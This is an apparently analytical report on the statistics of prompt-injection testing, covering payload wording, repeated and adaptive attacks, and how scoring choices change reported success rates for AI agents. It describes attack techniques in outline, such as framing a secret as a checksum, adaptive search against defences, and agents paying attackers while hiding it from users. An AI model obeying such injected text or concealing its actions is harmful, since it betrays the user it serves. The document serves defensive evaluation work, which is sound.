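| How the page presents the secret | Original wording | Range over five paraphrases | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a required checksum | 100% | 0–100% | 52% | 45 points |
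| As a configuration value | 100% | 0–70% | 14% | 28 points |

The original wordings were much stronger than the paraphrases. Rahman and Kim had picked these two pages because they did best, and the page that does best among several tends to succeed partly because of lucky phrasing. They could not have discovered this by repeating the original pages more times. A result of 20 out of 20 puts the success rate of that exact wording above 84%, but we can't infer from it how a paraphrase will do.

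An attacker can try several wordings and needs only one to work. Rahman and Kim therefore calculated the chance that at least one of k wordings succeeds when they are chosen at random from the five checksum paraphrases. For a model that leaked nothing in the original 200 attempts, that chance rises from 52% with one wording to 82% with two and 96% with three.

The 96% figure depends on choosing from a fixed set of five paraphrases. The published numbers fit a set in which two always worked, two never did and one worked six times out of ten, so anyone who picks three is almost certain to include a good one. An attacker who writes three new paraphrases of the same average quality has a lower chance of success, 1 − 0.48³, or 89%. The configuration mechanism is also much harder to exploit. Its numbers fit one paraphrase that worked seven times out of ten and four that never worked, so three wordings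 would succeed only 42% of the time. The finding that three wordings are enough is based on five texts for the better of two mechanisms, which Rahman and Kim had chosen for their strength.

Even so, rewording helps an attacker far more than repetition. Picking one of the same five checksum paraphrases at random and sending it three times would work about 59% of the time, compared with 52% for sending it once. Repetition would presumably help with only one of the five, since two never worked and two always did.

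Rahman and Kim then looked for new mechanisms by writing 13 more pages, each presenting the secret as another kind of technical field, such as a login credential or a tracking number. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 0 of 130 attempts. They had predicted that pages would succeed when the secret fit the field naturally, and they report that this was wrong. They ran 12 of these pages again, five times each, and the agent never tried to send anything out, so the pages had not come close to succeeding.

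The 130 trials give an upper bound of 2.9% for the leak rate, which is reasonable for these 13 pages. For newly written pages in general, the sample size is 13 rather than 130, and the Wilson upper bound is 23%.

A final experiment explains part of the failure. Rahman and Kim kept the text of the successful checksum page and changed only the name of the field and the clause that justified it. The page worked 10 times out of 10 with the original field, 0 times out of 20 with credential fields, and 10 times out of 40 with four arbitrary identifiers. The same kinds of identifier had never leaked on the newly written pages. Rahman and Kim conclude that the template is the part of the attack that an attacker can reuse. This is plausible, but they tested only one template on one old model. They also wrote all the pages by hand, and an automated search might have found new mechanisms that they missed.

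Jailbreak tests are sensitive to wording too. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small open models by adding and removing standard pieces of text around harmful requests. Even small changes could shift success rates by statistically significant amounts. The study also reviewed 40 papers on language model safety, only 10% of which used statistical methods to analyse the success rates they reported.

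### What 200 attempts are worth

Because wording matters so much, the number of different payloads usually limits a test more than the number of attempts. A short derivation shows by how much.

Suppose a tester draws J payloads at random from a large population and runs each one R times. Payload j succeeds with probability p_j, and the variance of p_j across the population is B, the between-payload variance. Results also vary between attempts with the same payload. For payload j this variance is p_j(1 − p_j), and its average over the population is W, the within-payload variance.

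The observed rate for one payload is p_j plus an error from sampling. The chance p_j contributes a variance of B, which repetition can't reduce because every repeat has the same p_j. The sampling error contributes W/R, since it averages out over R repeats. The overall rate is the mean over J independently drawn payloads, so its variance is

(B + W/R) / J = B/J + W/(JR).

Only the second term depends on the total number of attempts, JR. The first depends on the number of payloads alone.

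For an illustration, take B = 0.20 and W = 0.05, which are close to the values for Rahman and Kim's five checksum paraphrases. The two add up to 0.25, the variance of a single attempt when the average success rate is 50%. Dividing 0.25 by the variance of the observed rate gives the effective sample size, the number of fully independent attempts that would be equally informative. Here are five ways to spend 200 attempts:

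| Payloads | Repeats of each | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 45 points | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | 20 points | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 14 points | 12 |
| 40 | 5 | 7 points | 48 |
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 points | 200 |

With ten payloads run 20 times each, the variance is 0.20/10 + 0.05/200 = 0.02025, so the standard error is about 14 percentage points. These 200 attempts give about as much precision as 12 independent ones. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only ten payloads. Running each payload once would give a standard error of about 16 points, and running each a million times would still give about 14.

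If the tester only wants to know how the model does on these ten payloads, the term B/J disappears, because the tester isn't generalising to other payloads. The standard error is then the square root of 0.05/200, or 1.6 points. The same data can therefore support a precise statement about a fixed list of payloads and a very loose one about attacks of that kind. Researchers rarely make clear which of the two their published intervals describe. Rahman and Kim are an exception. They point out that their intervals leave out wording and differences between runs, and they treat their pooled rates as descriptions of the pages they happened to write.

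Repeats are more useful when payloads behave alike. If B were 0.01 and W were 0.24, ten payloads run 20 times each would have a standard error of under 5 points. A tester can check whether payloads behave alike by running a pilot with a few repeats of each, then estimating B as the variance of the observed rates across payloads minus W/R. With only ten payloads, this estimate is rough.

Differences between runs add a third term, the between-run variance divided by the number of separate runs. If the tester makes all 200 attempts in one afternoon, they count as one run, so the term stays at its full size no matter how many payloads are used.

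The derivation also assumes that the payloads are independent draws, and they often aren't. Wu and Lim's 510 cases combine 30 attacker goals with 17 situations, and the unrevised attack succeeded in nine of them, or 1.8%. Wilson's interval for 9 of 510 is 0.9% to 3.3%. But Wu and Lim trace all nine successes to a single goal, which involves calling out the emergency services, so the rate would have been zero without that goal. They therefore calculated their interval by repeatedly resampling whole goals and whole situations, which gave a range of 0% to 6.3%. This wider range better indicates what a different set of goals might have shown.

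### When the attacker can try again

An attacker who can send many emails cares about the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Testers often have a single-attempt success rate p, which doesn't reliably predict that chance. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that attempts are independent and that every case has the same chance of success, and measured results show that its predictions can be badly wrong.

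CAISI attempted each of its five injection tasks against the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the probability that all 25 would fail is 0.43^25, less than one in a billion. The most natural explanation is that the tasks had very different chances of success. Some succeeded on most attempts, so repetition added little, while others hardly ever succeeded, even after 25 tries.

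As a made-up example, if the five tasks had success chances of 99%, 95%, 70%, 21% and 0%, the average for one attempt would be 57%. With 25 attempts at each task, four would almost certainly succeed at least once and the fifth never would, so the average would be 80%.

Later models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface with no added safeguards, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) includes figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer releases have superseded all of these models. The last column is calculated by putting the single-attempt rate into the formula.

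| Model | One attempt | Within k attempts | Predicted with one common p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (later release) | 57% | 80% within 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

The prediction is too high in every row. For Opus 4.5 it is nearly right at ten attempts but far too high at 100, because by then the attacks have already succeeded on the easy cases and only hard ones remain. Repetition doesn't break everything, which helps defenders, but a single-attempt rate of 4.7% still makes the model look much safer than a 63% chance of a breach within 100 attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) note in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the formula need not hold when requests differ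 in difficulty or when the attacker adapts.

Adaptation can make the formula's prediction too low. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, giving an automated attacker up to 64 attempts per task and letting it revise the payload after each failure. The original payloads succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 2.05% against Claude Sonnet 5, both since superseded. From those rates, the formula predicts success on 27% and 73% of tasks within 64 attempts, but the attacker reached 65% and 31%. GPT-5.5 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 on a single attempt but was much more vulnerable to an attacker who could revise the payload. Testers therefore need to make all 64 attempts, under the conditions a real attacker would have, to measure how vulnerable a model is to that many.

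Making many attempts also produces lucky successes. A payload that works 4% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries, and a tester who stops at the first success might report it as a working attack. Wu and Lim guarded against this when they let a program revise the text of each attack up to 24 times. They made five fresh calls with the best version for each case and counted a success only if the model chose the attacker's action in at least three. A payload that works 4% of the time would pass that check less than 0.1% of the time. The number of successful cases rose from 9 to 18 out of 510. One case passed the check at an intermediate stage of the search but failed it at the end.

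A stricter rule counts a payload only if it succeeds every time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose this rule for jailbreaks in *The Great Pretender*, after noticing that a prompt from a method with a published success rate of 80% might work in only five of ten attempts. The choice of rule can change the reported result completely. A payload that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten. The first figure is relevant to someone defending a mailbox against repeated emails, and the second to a developer choosing a payload for regression tests.

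## Which attacks does a payload set stand for?

The intervals calculated so far assume that payloads are drawn at random from a known population of attacks. No prompt injection test meets that assumption, because nobody has a list of all the texts an attacker might write. Testers write payloads themselves, copy them from published work or run a program that searches for them. A 95% interval then describes what would happen if the same process produced more payloads. If a tester asked a colleague for ten ideas, the interval describes results for that colleague's ideas. Two careful testers who use different processes can therefore publish narrow intervals for the same model in the same setting that don't overlap, without either having made a mistake.

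### Where the payloads come from

Copying payloads from a public set is cheap and makes results easy to compare. But model makers can read the same sets and train on them, and a filter can learn to recognise the texts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, point out that the texts in these sets worked against some earlier model when they came out. A model that resists all of them may resist injection in general, or it may only resist that set. In *PISmith* (2026), every static attack failed against an agent built on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that is now superseded. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for each success, reached a success rate of 95%. (The paper scores trained attackers on both one attempt and ten, but static texts on only one, so extra attempts may explain part of such a gap.)

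Payloads from a single author have a different weakness, which is that they draw on one person's few ideas and habitual phrasing. Rahman and Kim's 13 unsuccessful new pages all came from a single mistaken theory. Using more authors helps. In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, over 500 participants collectively broke every one of a selected group of scenarios and defences, while an automated search broke 69%. This compares the best of a crowd with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program.

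Many sets contain only payloads that have already succeeded against an earlier target. This raises the success rate if the new target shares the earlier one's weaknesses and lowers it if the maker has since fixed them, so the direction of the bias is often unknown. It also distorts comparisons between models, since the model used to select the payloads starts at a disadvantage.

Sets of real attacks are also selective, but in a different way. *BrowseSafe++* took its injections from web pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. The researchers started with about 1.15 million pages that a classifier had flagged or that matched one of 25 text patterns. After removing duplicates, they had three language models judge each page twice and kept pages with at least four of the six votes. That left 58,036 pages, which later checks reduced to 32,187. Each step favours injections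 that look like injections. A payload that passes for an ordinary notice could drop out at the start, so the set can't show how common or how successful such payloads are.

### Attacks made for the target

CAISI measured how much the choice of attacks matters by running different attacks on the same model, the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model, now superseded, had been among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote new attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in the Workspace application. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks they had set aside.

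Setting tasks aside guards against an attack that works only on the few requests it was tuned to, so the 81% is good evidence about other user tasks of the same kind. It is the score of the strongest new attack the team found, not an average over new attacks. Picking the best of several attacks can inflate its score, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points. The new attacks also worked in the other three applications, which the team hadn't designed them for.

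Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern across 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These attacks repeat a loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring how close each comes to the goal, and using the promising ones to propose more. People ran the loop by hand in the competition, and programs ran it using search, reinforcement learning or gradient calculations.

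Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to resist injection, the static attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search 96%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a low rate on a small static set can give a false sense of security, and that an evaluation can fail to break a defence but can't prove it secure.

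Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power and sometimes information that a real attacker might lack, such as a detector's confidence score after each try. They wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, whatever resources that took. A company that mostly receives recycled attacks may learn more from a static test, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. Success rates can differ widely between recycled and revised attacks. Across the seven models attacked in *BrowseSafe++*, unchanged injections from real websites succeeded on at most 4% of tasks, and revised ones on 31% to 95%.

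Adaptive tests have the same sampling problem, because their results depend on the attacker. Meta-SecAlign has at least three adaptive results. Nasr and colleagues report a 96% success rate, and Chen and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded in 7 of 32 cases (22%). *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports success in 5 of 40 cases (12.5%), using a genetic search taken from Nasr and colleagues' work but with a 4-billion-parameter model proposing the texts. The same search succeeded in only 7 of the 40 cases on the model without Meta-SecAlign's training, so the low rate owes a lot to the attacker or to the limits of the 8-billion-parameter model under attack. The three tests also differ in their tasks and do not all use the same size of model. An adaptive success rate means little unless the tester states which attacker produced it, how many tries the attacker had and what feedback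 it received.

### Thousands of successes from a few ideas

Developers often run an automated attacker against their own model, collect every payload that works and train the model to resist them. To test whether a bigger collection produces a safer model, He and colleagues used two attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both train a language model to write injections.

PISmith and RL-Hammer each attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 pairs of user and injection tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 successful payloads, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. He et al. then trained one copy of the model on each set of payloads, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for finishing the user task without doing the injected one. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks absent from training,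 one static and two adaptive, and reported the highest of the three success rates for each copy. That rate was 19 of 40 cases for the copy trained on PISmith's payloads and 11 of 40 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

They repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, in which the model learns to copy the actions it took when there was no injection. They also built their own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red, which earns an extra reward for a successful payload if the tool hasn't used that payload's strategy before.

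| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's payloads | PISmith's payloads | PIPETTE-Red's payloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four rows, but in two of those the difference was only one or two cases. On Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 payloads. The claim that more payloads can leave a model less robust therefore depends mostly on the first row.

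For example, if one copy fails 19 of 40 cases and the other fails 11, the Wilson intervals are 33–63% and 16–43%, which overlap. Because both copies faced the same cases, it is better to compare only the cases where one copy failed and the other didn't. The totals alone don't show how many such cases there are. If the 11 failures were all among the 19, there would be eight, all failed by the same copy, and chance would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If the two sets of failures had no case in common, the split would be 19 to 11, and chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 20% of the time.

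The 40 cases are also unusually hard. He and colleagues chose them because static attacks had already broken them on the untrained Qwen3-4B, and they describe the result as a stress test rather than an estimate for AgentDojo as a whole. With no attack present, the safer copy completed 53 of 97 user tasks and the other completed 59, so some of the safer copy's apparent resistance may come from being less able to carry out any task, including an attacker's.

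The size of the collection is probably not to blame, since PIPETTE-Red's set for Qwen3-4B was the largest of all, at 8,299 payloads, and produced the most robust model under both training methods. He and colleagues think variety is what matters. Rewarding an attacker only for success gives it an incentive to reuse the first trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers found that their attacker could satisfy this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences.

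To measure strategies instead of wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful payload redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned the descriptions into vectors and learned 32 recurring patterns from them, *d*₁ to *d*₃₂. For a new attack with description vector *x*, they look for weights γ that minimise

½‖x − Σ γₖdₖ‖² + λ Σ|γₖ|.

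The first term is small when the known patterns add up to a close match for the new description. The second keeps the number of patterns low, so that the method can't explain everything with a little of each. Another language model then reads the top patterns and grades how completely they account for the new attack. He and colleagues convert this grade to a scale from 0 to 1.

They applied this score to a set of attacks that forge chat formatting, which none of the tools had seen. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off near 0.20, and adding thousands of payloads hardly improved its coverage. PISmith's collection stopped improving after about 50 of its 250 training steps, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. These scores support the explanation, but they cover only one type of attack, and PIPETTE-Red had an advantage because it trained on the same kind of score. He and colleagues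 haven't checked the grader against human judgement, and they don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap in robustness.

Reusing a strategy across payloads limits a test set in the same way as repeating one payload. Suppose the variance in success rates between strategies is 0.10, and all other variation between attempts has a variance of 0.15. A thousand different payloads, each run once, give a standard error of 14 percentage points if they use five strategies and under 5 points if they use 50.

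### One message or a whole conversation

A set can also leave out a whole type of attack. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares single-message attacks with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker reads the replies and adapts. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and stands to gain if models look unsafe without extra protection. They tested 15 closed models from five companies, using 2,006 single messages on each model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Newer releases have since superseded the OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models.

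The two tests ranked the models differently:

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Single-message attacks succeeded almost equally often against Nova 2 Lite, an Amazon model, and Grok 4.1 Fast. Of all 15 models, multi-turn attacks succeeded least often against Nova 2 Lite and most often against Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.4 looked far safer than Nova 2 Lite on single messages but less safe on multi-turn attacks.

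These gaps are too large to be sampling error, but the number of turns may not be the only cause, because the two tests use different collections of attacks. If the goals were the same, an attacker with several turns could open with the single message and then keep trying, so its chance of eventual success should be at least as high. Yet success rates against all three Amazon models were 26 to 35 points lower in the multi-turn test. Different goals or the counting method could explain this. The multi-turn rate is the share of individual attacks that succeed, and each conversation contains about 4.8 attacks. A conversation in which one of five attacks succeeds therefore counts as one success and four failures, even though the attacker got through.

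Grouping also makes the multi-turn rates less precise than they look. Each model faced roughly 466 attacks in about 97 conversations. For GPT-5.4, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if every attack is independent, but nearly 9 if the attacks within each conversation either all succeed or all fail.

Much of the test appears to concern jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. Its main technique labels include two forms of direct prompt injection and three forms of jailbreak. The content types with the highest single-turn success are hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and the multi-turn categories include murder and bomb threats. These are all typical subjects of jailbreaks. Conley and Chang tested the base models without the system prompts and surrounding software of a deployed product, and they acknowledge that attacks involving tools may be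 under-represented. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, nevertheless reported that the models were susceptible to "multi-turn prompt injection attacks".

The comparison is therefore good evidence that single-turn and multi-turn tests can rank models differently. It is weak evidence about how any of these models would handle a malicious email, because the sender of such an email often has only one message to work with and sees no reply. Conley and Chang also chose their prompts partly because they had high success rates, and they warn against reading the results as estimates of how often attacks succeed in the real world.

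### Describing what a set covers

Since testers can't sample from all possible attacks, they can at least describe the ones they ran. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a news report on the PIPETTE study, suggests asking a vendor how many distinct techniques its tests covered, not how many attacks succeeded. Technique is one of several dimensions that matter:

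| Dimension | What to report |
|---|---|
| Template | The number of distinct templates and how many payloads came from each |
| Goal | Each injection task, with its own success rate |
| Place of injection | The type of source, such as an email or web page, and the position within it |
| Language | The language of the payload and of the text around it |
| Turns | How many messages the attacker sends, and whether it sees the replies |

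Attack success rates can vary widely with the attacker's goal. In the adaptive tests in *BrowseSafe++*, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 81% of the time when the goal was to alter the agent's answer and 29% when it was to change something in an application, such as a file or a message. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 41% and 8%. A set made up mostly of attacks that alter answers would therefore make both models look much more vulnerable than one made up mostly of attacks that change files. Both models have since been superseded.

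Language needs two entries, one for the injection and one for the surrounding text, because the two often differ. In 24% of the page pairs in *BrowseSafe++*, the injection shares no language with the page, most often because an English injection sits on a page in another language. A test that only puts English payloads in English emails doesn't cover such mismatches.

A plain count of templates can mislead if most payloads come from one of them. The effective number of templates, a measure borrowed from ecology, accounts for this. It equals 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of payloads from template i. Ten templates with 100 payloads each have an effective number of 10. If one template instead supplies 910 of the 1,000 payloads and the other nine supply ten each, the effective number is 1.2.

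No set can cover every combination of these dimensions. *BrowseSafe++* distinguishes 24 attack types, 6 goals, 18 positions on the page and 12 types of website, which makes 31,104 combinations. Even if its 38,675 pairs were spread evenly, each combination would have little more than one. Testers can still report totals for each dimension and for the pairs of dimensions they consider most important, including any categories or combinations with no payloads.

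They can also check whether their templates are a good guide to new ones. They leave out all the payloads from one template, predict its success rate from the rest, and repeat this for each template. If the errors are large, the overall rate is a poor guide to a template nobody has tried. Small errors are less informative. In Rahman and Kim's first test, none of the ten classes of attack ever worked, so predicting each class from the others would have produced no errors, yet variations on one of those classes then succeeded 40% of the time.

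## How does the scoring of success change the result?

Two testers can run the same payloads on the same version, see identical behaviour and still report different attack success rates if they count different events as success. Even when they agree on the event, their scorer can be wrong about whether it happened. Errors in a small share of attempts have little effect on a success rate of 60%, but they can account for most of a rate of 3%.

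### Five ways to score the same attempts

Suppose an email tells an assistant with access to a bank account to pay $500 to an attacker. The table shows how five scorers would mark five made-up attempts.

| What the assistant does | Payload passed the filter | Account number in the reply | Transfer tool called | Payment completed | Completed and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the user, quoting the account number | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
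| Asks whether to pay the account, quoting its number | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Calls the tool with a digit missing and says nothing | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pays, and gives the details in its reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pays, and doesn't mention it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The scorers give success rates of 100%, 60%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The two 60% rates match by coincidence, because they count different attempts as successes. The scorer that searches the reply for the account number counts the warning as a success and misses the hidden payment, the worst outcome for the user.

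Published studies use all of these definitions. Wang (2026), in *AttackEval*, counts an attack as successful if it gets past a filter and reaches the model. With no filter in place, all ten types of attack score 100% by definition, whatever a model would have done with them. Wang calculated, rather than measured, the paper's highest rate against its strictest filter, which is 97.6% for a combination of two techniques. Their separate rates of 76% and 44% would give 86.6% if the techniques worked independently, and Wang added a "synergy bonus" of 11 percentage points.

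Getting past a filter is much easier than hijacking a model. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested 210 injected documents on three filters and two small Qwen2.5 models, which have since been superseded. The weakest filter let through 199 of the documents (95%), but only 40% of the 210 both passed that filter and worked on the larger model.

Studies of agents usually count actions, but they differ on how complete the action must be. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*Your AI, My Shell*, 2025) hid instructions in configuration files read by the coding editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They counted an attack as successful if the editor ran the malicious command, whether or not the command achieved its purpose. They report success rates of 41% to 84% for 2025 versions of the editors. In a sample they checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the malicious action. If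 that share held for all the attacks counted as successful, a rate of 84% would fall to about 75% when only completed actions were counted.

Some researchers report more than one outcome. *Render Before Reading* (2026) scores 130 AgentDojo cases by a strict rule, which requires the attacker's exact goal, and by a relaxed rule, which accepts a call to the right tool with wrong or missing details. *LivePI* (2026) uses a model to judge separately whether the agent followed the injection and whether the attacker got what they wanted. In the large public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an attack usually counts as a success only if the agent also hides it from the user.

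The right definition of success depends on the question. Someone studying whether a model obeys injected text should count even failed attempts to carry it out, while someone estimating losses should count completed payments. But subtracting one kind of rate from the other doesn't show which model is safer. Fisher's calm system note, for example, produced the code string far more often than a refund, and both rates are correct.

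A single average can also combine different kinds of success. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a chatbot has abandoned its role, text similarity to detect a leaked system prompt, and a safety classifier to detect harmful replies. *COPEX* (2026) scores 10 types of attack mainly with programs and 15 with a language model. An average over these types changes with their proportions, so readers need the separate rates.

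### Replies that quote the attack

Fisher found that his scorer counted the code string wherever it appeared in a reply, so it marked models as compromised even when they had answered the weather question, pointed out the injection and quoted the string. This was one of four scoring and design faults he found, and each affected a main figure. He had saved every raw reply, so he could rescore them all without repeating the attempts.

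Checking for tool calls avoids this mistake, because quoting an account number doesn't move money, but it can miss partial compliance. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which used TypeSafe AI's Jev model to detect successful attacks, found such cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark that counts only calls to the attacker's tool. In some attacks that InjecAgent scored as failures, the tested model had passed the attacker's request on to the user and offered to make the $500 transfer.

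A language model used as a scorer can recognise partial compliance, but it may also count an attack as successful when it did no damage. *INFUSE* (2026) describes a database task in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, started to issue commands that echoed the injected instruction. The scoring model marked the agent as compromised, but a program that checked for altered credentials, leaked files and changes under the attacker's control found none. Both results may be correct, since the scoring model was checking for influence and the program for damage.

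### What the model does without the payload

Models sometimes do what an attacker wants with no attack present. Testers can measure how often this happens by repeating each attempt with the payload removed and everything else unchanged. In *LongPIBench* (2026), an old DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters met the attacker's goal in 2% of email summaries without an injection and in 34% to 79% with one, depending on the attack. The 2% rate is too low to make much difference to the attacks' measured success.

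How success is scored can change the result a great deal when the injected task resembles ordinary work. Some of Liu and colleagues' payloads ask a coding editor to list environment variables or search for files, which it may do anyway. Their scorer ignores routine setup commands, but otherwise it can count an injection as successful if the command the editor ran shares a single word with the expected one.

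One experiment partly addresses this concern by changing the text around the request in 20 payloads about collecting data. Two versions still succeeded 17 and 19 times out of 20, while two with less persuasive framing succeeded zero times and one time. The editor therefore rarely ran these commands on its own. But the experiment doesn't cover payloads about exploring the system, which succeeded 91% of the time and are more likely to match something the editor would have done anyway.

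A good clean run removes only the instruction. *AgentSpy* (2026) tested a coding agent with files that told it to run a malicious script. In the clean runs, the researchers deleted the instruction but left the script in the folder to see whether the agent would run it unprompted. With the instruction present, the agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs. A clean run also needs a system unchanged by earlier runs. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) gives every run a fresh copy of the same records, so an email sent in one attempt can't count as a success in the next.

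Biswas subtracts the success rate in clean runs from the rate in attacked runs. Rahman and Kim pair each attacked run with a clean one and count a leak only if the clean run had none. The results are close when the clean rate is near zero but can differ when it is higher. If an agent leaks 40% of the time under attack and 10% of the time without one, subtraction gives 30%, while pairing independent runs gives 0.40 × 0.90, or 36%. Pairing can also produce apparent successes for a payload that does nothing. If the agent leaks 10% of the time in both conditions, 9% of independent pairs will show a leak in the attacked run only. Subtraction gives zero on average, so it is the better estimate of what the payload adds.

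### Weak models and blocked tasks

A model can also score well because it fails at the attacker's task, as Command R+ probably did on AgentDojo. According to *Just Ask Jev*, the benchmark Open-Prompt-Injection measures whether the model answers the injected task correctly, so a model that obeys the attacker but gets the answer wrong counts as having resisted. With a small Qwen model as the target and under the original labels, Jev gave a randomly chosen successful attack a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one only 23% of the time, which is worse than guessing. After the researchers corrected the labels, it did so 97.5% of the time.

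An attack can fail because the model is cautious, just as it can fail because the model is incompetent. In *Render Before Reading*, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, under the default system prompt. In the transcripts, the model often put off financial actions pending more details, so the researchers added a system prompt with a statement that it had enough information to act. The zero result under the default prompt may be accurate for that setting, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the attacks.

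An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, so a filter can lower the rate by stopping the agent from working. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the filter PIGuard on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter reduced the success rate of a static attack from under 10% to zero, but the share of user tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 89.5% to 54.4%.

AgentDojo therefore has two other measures, which *SecOPD* (2026) defines as the share of user tasks completed without an injection and the share completed with one. The attacker and the user can both succeed in the same attempt, since an agent may summarise the email and also send the money. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a small model, gives the attack success rate and the share of user tasks completed under attack. Readers also need the share completed without an attack, to see whether a failure comes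 from the injection or from the model's ordinary limits.

Testing whether a model can do each injection task when the user asks for it allows a rough adjustment for capability. Suppose a weak model completes 40% of the tasks when the user asks, and attacks on it succeed 10% of the time. A strong model completes all of them, and attacks on it succeed 20% of the time. If each model is as capable under attack as it is when the user asks, the weak one attempted about 25% of the injected tasks and the strong one 20%. The weak model is safer under these attacks, even though it is slightly worse at ignoring them.

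### How small errors swamp low rates

Two numbers describe a scorer's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. If the true success rate is p, then

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The measured success rate includes both the real successes the scorer catches and the failures it wrongly counts as successes. When attacks rarely succeed, almost every attempt is a failure, so even a small error rate on failures produces many false successes.

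Take a scorer with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and two models with true success rates of 1.0% and 0.5%:

| True rate | Real successes found | False successes | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.95% | 2.97% | 3.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.48% | 2.99% | 3.5% |

One model is twice as vulnerable as the other, but their observed success rates are almost the same because of scoring errors. About three quarters of the successes recorded for the more vulnerable model are false, and a model that never followed an injection would still have an observed rate of 3%. The errors also make the difference between the models harder to detect. A tester using this scorer would need about 26,000 independent attempts per model for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, compared with about 4,700 using a perfect scorer.

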